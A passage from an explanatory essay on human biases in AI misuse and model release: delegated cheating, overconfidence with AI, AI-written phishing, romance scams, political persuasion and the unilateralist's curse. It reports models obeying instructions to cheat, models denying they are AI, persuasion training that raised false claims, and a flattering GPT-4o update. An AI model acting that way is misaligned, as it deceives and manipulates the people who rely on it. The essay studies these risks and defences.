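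Cheating a laboratory out of 25 cents is far less serious than the misuse described in earlier sections, and the finding probably applies best to wrongs that people already half excuse. Köbis and colleagues mention a rental-pricing program, marketed as taking every opportunity to raise prices, that engaged in illegal price fixing. A landlord could use such a program without ever proposing a conspiracy. Moral distance explains less about the extortionist of 2025, who gave Claude Code detailed instructions and a false story about security testing, and who had no apparent need for self-deception.

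Delegation can also improve behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more when they let programs play for them in a game where a group must save enough together to avoid a shared loss. The same paper cites a study in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person. The effect of delegation seems to depend on the task and on how people give instructions.

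### Are AI users overconfident?

People who use AI tend to overrate their own performance. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people answered 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test with help from ChatGPT. On average they got 13 right, compared with about 9.5 for an earlier group without AI, but they thought they had got 16.5. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers (77 on a scale of 100) as in their right ones (82). Those who knew more about the technology judged their performance slightly less accurately. A second experiment offered 452 people money for accurate self-assessment and had similar results.

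People overrate themselves without AI too, so AI may not have caused the whole gap. An experiment in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) gives better evidence that it contributes. Participants worked on reasoning problems, in some cases with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people without AI answered about 46% correctly. Accuracy rose to 71% when the chatbot was right and fell to about 31% when it was wrong. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong advice around 80% of the time, and access to it made people more confident even when the advice was wrong.

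Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender". Shaw told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that AI "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt", unlike a human adviser who sometimes admits to not knowing. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a later experiment in which researchers deliberately used a model that was usually wrong on their questions. Participants with access to it answered 9% correctly, and paying them for accuracy raised this only to 16%, still below the 27% that people managed without AI.

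None of these participants was trying to commit a crime, so applying the results to attackers involves some guesswork. Overconfidence could lead people to try attacks they would otherwise have thought too difficult, but it could also make them fail. In an invented example, 100 people attempt an attack and 10 succeed. Overconfidence then doubles the number of attackers by drawing in 100 less able people, of whom 3 succeed. If the original attackers stay careful, the number of successful attacks rises to 13. If they start trusting the model's mistakes and only 6 of them succeed, it falls to 9.

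Failed attempts can do harm too. A novice who breaks into a hospital's network without understanding it might shut down a system by accident, and the police have to investigate failures as well as successes.

Overconfidence probably matters less in work that gives quick feedback. A password either works or doesn't, and the Chinese spies who used Claude in 2025 learned to check the ones it gave them. In Active Site's laboratory trial, participants with AI became less convinced over the weeks that it was helping, presumably because their experiments kept failing. People answering logic questions got no such correction. Attackers are therefore most likely to stay overconfident about things that give no early warning, such as their chance of getting caught. The man in Addis Ababa who edited his CV on the server he was attacking from may be an example, though people also made careless mistakes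 before AI.

### How AI-written messages fool people

Scams exploit habits that usually serve people well. People follow instructions that appear to come from an IT department because most such messages are genuine, and they hurry to meet deadlines because most deadlines are real. They trust an email that mentions a colleague or a current project because the sender usually does know them. Scammers who can imitate these signs of authority, urgency and familiarity can get people to comply without breaking into a computer system.

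Hazell never sent the AI-written spear-phishing emails to their intended targets, so we don't know how many people would have clicked. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) has since tested how many people click, using 7,741 addresses at a university as part of its security training. A program searched the web for each address, summarised what it found about the person and wrote them a tailored email.

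| Type of email | Number sent | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by people | 100 | 24.2% |

AI wrote generic emails no better than people did, and its personalised emails did less than half as well as ones personalised by hand. But AI was faster and cheaper. The researchers needed nearly 12 hours to write 100 personalised emails, while their program produced one every 45 seconds for about 3 cents. At a click rate of 10%, each click cost around 30 cents.

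The university had warned its staff about phishing a week before the emails began, so other targets might have clicked more often. On the other hand, the researchers had the emails bypass the spam filter. This may not have mattered much, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails in a separate test. They also measured clicks, and some people who click on a link will notice something wrong before they type in a password.

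Restricting access to the best models would not have stopped these emails, because Czybik and colleagues used only open-weight models on their own hardware. The models that produced the emails had between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Closed models might write more convincing emails, but a criminal satisfied with a 10% click rate doesn't need them.

In a smaller experiment, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, divided 101 participants into four groups. Phishing emails written entirely by AI got 54% of people to click, the same as emails by human experts, while the control emails got 12%. With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between AI and the experts. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times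 more profitable.

Familiarity seems to work better than pressure in these phishing emails. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), seven of the ten emails that readers found most suspicious were only weakly personalised, compared with two of the ten least suspicious. The most suspicious included scare messages and romantic lures, which tend to come from strangers. Recipients of the personalised AI emails in Czybik and colleagues' study also reported little pressure to click, although only 19 people across the whole study completed the survey. People trained mainly to distrust urgent messages may therefore miss the more dangerous ones.

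In longer scams, the victim comes to trust a person who doesn't exist. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied criminal compounds in Southeast Asia where workers, many of them trafficked, befriend strangers online for weeks before steering them into fake investments. Some compounds use faked video when a victim asks for a call, so seeing a face no longer proves much. In one compound division mapped in the study, 87% of the staff did routine chatting that a language model could take over.

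Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers exchange messages for a week with two partners. The volunteers believed both were people, but one was a language model. They trusted the model more and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the human's. The sample is very small, and the human partner was an experimenter, who may be less practised at befriending people than a professional scammer. Still, the result suggests that a language model can build the kind of trust scammers rely on. Three widely used content filters detected none of the scam conversations, because befriending someone looks harmless until the request for money.

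Language models can also change people's political opinions. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in total. In the first, a short text conversation with a closed model raised support by about 20 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. A campaign video raised it by 13.5 points. The comparison slightly favours the chatbots, which typically wrote more than 600 words and could answer objections, while the videos lasted a minute at most. The researchers asked for opinions straight afterwards, so the effect might have faded within days. The models never refused to argue for the assigned side, which is unsurprising because political persuasion is legal and common.

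Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and found that the most effective ways to make a model persuasive also led it to make more false claims. These were extra training for persuasion, which made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions, which made them up to 27% more persuasive. Anyone with a model's weights can give it this extra training, and a closed developer could do so without telling its users.

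Automation bias, which is undue trust in a machine's output, makes a deceptive chatbot more dangerous than a deceptive leaflet. The experiments on cognitive surrender suggest that many people would accept the chatbot's false claims and feel more certain afterwards. But trust in a machine can also protect people if the machine is good at the task. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check 381 emails for phishing, and it classified 97% of them correctly without flagging any genuine email as phishing.

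### Biases of the people who decide on release

Developers and officials can be biased too. The examples below apply well-known psychological findings to release decisions, but the original research was about other risks, and most of the participants were members of the public.

Availability bias is the tendency to judge an event as more likely when examples come easily to mind. It may have shaped OpenAI's early plans. The company prepared for disinformation when the topic was constantly in the news, but much of the misuse of GPT-3 took other forms. Published incidents don't reliably correct this bias, because most come from closed developers, who can see misuse of their models.

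People also fear some risks out of proportion to the number of deaths they cause. The psychologist Paul Slovic found that the public rates a risk as greater when it seems uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and imposed without consent. Nuclear power frightened the public more than it frightened experts, who relied more on estimates of yearly deaths. An engineered pandemic has all the features that Slovic associated with dread, while fraud has few of them. Closed developers guard against misuse much better in biology than in most other subjects. This may reflect dread, but the extra protection is also sensible because a pandemic could kill millions. Slovic thought that the public's concerns included reasonable values that a death count leaves out.

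Omission bias makes harm from an action seem worse than equal or greater harm from doing nothing. In experiments by Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron, many people rejected a hypothetical vaccine that might kill a child, even when the disease was more likely to kill the child. A developer can be blamed for publishing weights that a criminal misuses, but hardly anyone will blame the developer of a closed model if a village clinic is hacked because it couldn't get the model to check its software.

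Motivated reasoning means demanding less evidence for conclusions one wants to reach. It differs from lying because the person sincerely believes the conclusion. Both sides of the dispute over open and closed release have commercial reasons to prefer one answer. Researchers can have other motives, such as wanting others to use a model they spent two years building.

Each of these biases can push a decision either way.

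| Bias | How it can favour closed release | How it can favour open release |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | A memorable attack makes misuse seem more common than it is | A memorable refusal, such as the ones Hugging Face met during its break-in, makes filters seem more obstructive than they are |
| Dread | A pandemic is easier to picture than years of slightly faster medical research | A dictator with sole control of AI is easier to picture than thousands of small frauds |
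| Omission bias | Publishing feels like causing the harm that follows | Where publishing is normal, forbidding it feels like the harmful act |
| Motivated reasoning | A company that sells access finds evidence of danger convincing | A company that sells chips finds evidence of benefits convincing |

Accusing an opponent of bias settles very little. A supporter of open release can accuse Anthropic of motivated reasoning, and Anthropic can accuse Nvidia of the same. Both accusations could be true without either company being wrong about the risk.

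It is useful to look for ways to limit these biases. A developer worried about omission bias could imagine that its model were already public and ask whether it would pay someone to delete every copy. If it wouldn't, its reluctance to publish may come partly from not wanting to be the one who acts. The test is imperfect because it ignores that a decision to withhold the model can be reversed later, while a decision to publish can't.

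Setting thresholds before testing a model helps counter motivated reasoning, because people find it harder to excuse a bad result once they have written down what counts as one. This works best when outsiders can see the thresholds, but OpenAI did not let outsiders see those for gpt-oss.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if nobody is biased, a group of developers can release dangerous models too often. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone, whatever the others think. It gives the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought European rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many others could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

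In their model, everyone wants what is best for the public and makes an honest estimate of the action's value. Each estimate contains a random error, as likely to be too high as too low. When an action is actually harmful, most people will see that it is, but the most optimistic person may not, and one person is enough. If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly judging the action to be good, and their errors are independent, then

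chance that at least one of them acts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging an open release safe. The chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With ten developers, it is 65%. To lower the chance for five developers to 10%, each would have to reduce its own chance of a mistake to about 2%.

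The curse also strengthens the argument that withholding a model is pointless. In this example, a developer that correctly judges its model unsafe still faces a 34% chance that one of the other four will publish. If it counts that possible release as part of its baseline, it may publish too.

Additional developers raise the chance of a mistake by less if they all tend to make the same mistakes. They might all rely on one flawed safety test, for example, or all feel reassured by a rival's release. If their judgments are identical, five developers are no more likely to make a mistake than one.

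| Five developers, each with a 10% chance of wrongly judging a release safe | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| At least one judges it safe | 41% | 10% |
| At least three judge it safe | 0.9% | 10% |
| All five judge it safe | 0.001% | 10% |

Shared errors therefore make a mistaken release less likely, but they also remove the warning that disagreement would have given. A majority vote would cut the chance of a mistaken release from 41% to under 1% if errors were independent, but it would not help if they were identical. AI developers' errors are probably partly shared, because developers use many of the same tests and read the same research but test their own models in different ways. If their judgments were identical half the time and independent otherwise, the chance of at least one mistaken release would be about 25%.

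Bostrom and colleagues also suggest remedies other than voting. People can share their evidence before deciding. They can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by recognising that if they alone favour an action, they have probably overestimated its value. A sensible developer would therefore demand a larger margin of safety when more others could publish. A more formal agreement has a precedent in 1974, when American biologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. They kept to the pause until a conference at Asilomar agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975.

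Such an agreement works only if nearly everyone who could publish joins. An agreement among American companies, for example, wouldn't have bound Z.ai or Moonshot. Bostrom and colleagues point out that deferring to national laws can recreate the problem among countries, since the country with the most favorable view of an action will be the most likely to allow it.

A good objection to deferring to the majority is that a lot of progress came from people who ignored it. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of those with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, goes further and defends unilateral action in general. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that in the past other pressures to conform may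 have made some extra boldness useful. Neither reply is conclusive. But because published weights can't be recalled, the case for caution is stronger for open-weight models than for most inventions by people who ignored the majority.

The same arithmetic can make a group too cautious when any member can block an action. Anthropic and the US government both review applications for the company's highest access tier. If an applicant needed approval from both, and each independently rejected 10% of deserving applicants, together they would reject 19%. Adding more reviewers would keep out more criminals but also turn away more defenders.

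### Is misuse a human problem that access rules can't solve?

The dice experiments are strong evidence that access rules can do a lot to reduce misuse without making people more virtuous, even if misuse comes from greed, self-deception and misplaced trust. Köbis and colleagues assigned people at random, so the groups should have been about equally honest to begin with, but the share who cheated varied enormously with how participants gave instructions.

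Access rules also limit what people with bad intentions can do. A criminal who wants to build exploits may be just as greedy with a weak model as with Mythos, but will get less done with the weak one. Access rules limit phishing much less, because small open-weight models are already good enough for it and its success depends mostly on the victim's trust.

A closed service can use its design to counter some biases. Köbis and colleagues advise against interfaces that let people claim ignorance of how the machine will interpret their instructions. A tax-return service could make customers confirm each figure instead of offering to "maximise your refund". The service could also add a warning to each request. In the dice experiments, general reminders about honesty had little effect on most of the models. The most effective measure was a sentence at the end of the user's instructions that explicitly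 prohibited false reports of the rolls. Such prohibitions are hard to apply widely because someone has to foresee each kind of cheating. A person who runs an open-weight model can also leave them out.

Closed models don't necessarily behave better than open ones. In the dice experiment, when no warning was added, the open-weight Llama 3.3 obeyed 79% of the instructions to cheat fully, while the three closed models obeyed 98%.

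Services could also make their users less overconfident. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* quotes Fernandes calling for platforms that "encourage our reflection process". A chatbot might ask users to explain an answer in their own words before they rely on it. That would annoy many customers, so a company competing for them has little reason to try it first.

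For the same reason, the developer of a closed service can exploit users' biases as well as counter them. It can train a model to sound certain or to flatter users, and OpenAI unintentionally made GPT-4o flattering with an update in April 2025. A developer could also make its model favour certain political views or products, and users would have trouble noticing because they see only their own conversations. Chen and colleagues warn that whoever gained control of a widely trusted model could use it for mass persuasion. Open weights offer some protection, since researchers can study a fixed copy and users can switch to another version. But anyone who builds an app on an open-weight model can manipulate its users in the same way.

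When Gressel and colleagues told models from the major companies to pose as human, the models denied being AI even to someone who asked directly. Companies that run closed services could protect users by making their models admit to being AI, though this would make the models somewhat less useful to customers who want role-play. The makers of open-weight models could train theirs to admit it too, but a scammer could remove the training.

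Other biases remain whichever way developers release their models. People will still trust familiar names and obey apparent authority, and the officials and executives who set access rules will still misjudge risks. Czybik and colleagues conclude that organisations should plan for some staff to click on phishing links. They recommend requiring a second proof of identity at login, so that a stolen password isn't enough, and limiting what each account can access. These measures work equally well whether the email was written by Claude, a downloaded model or a person.
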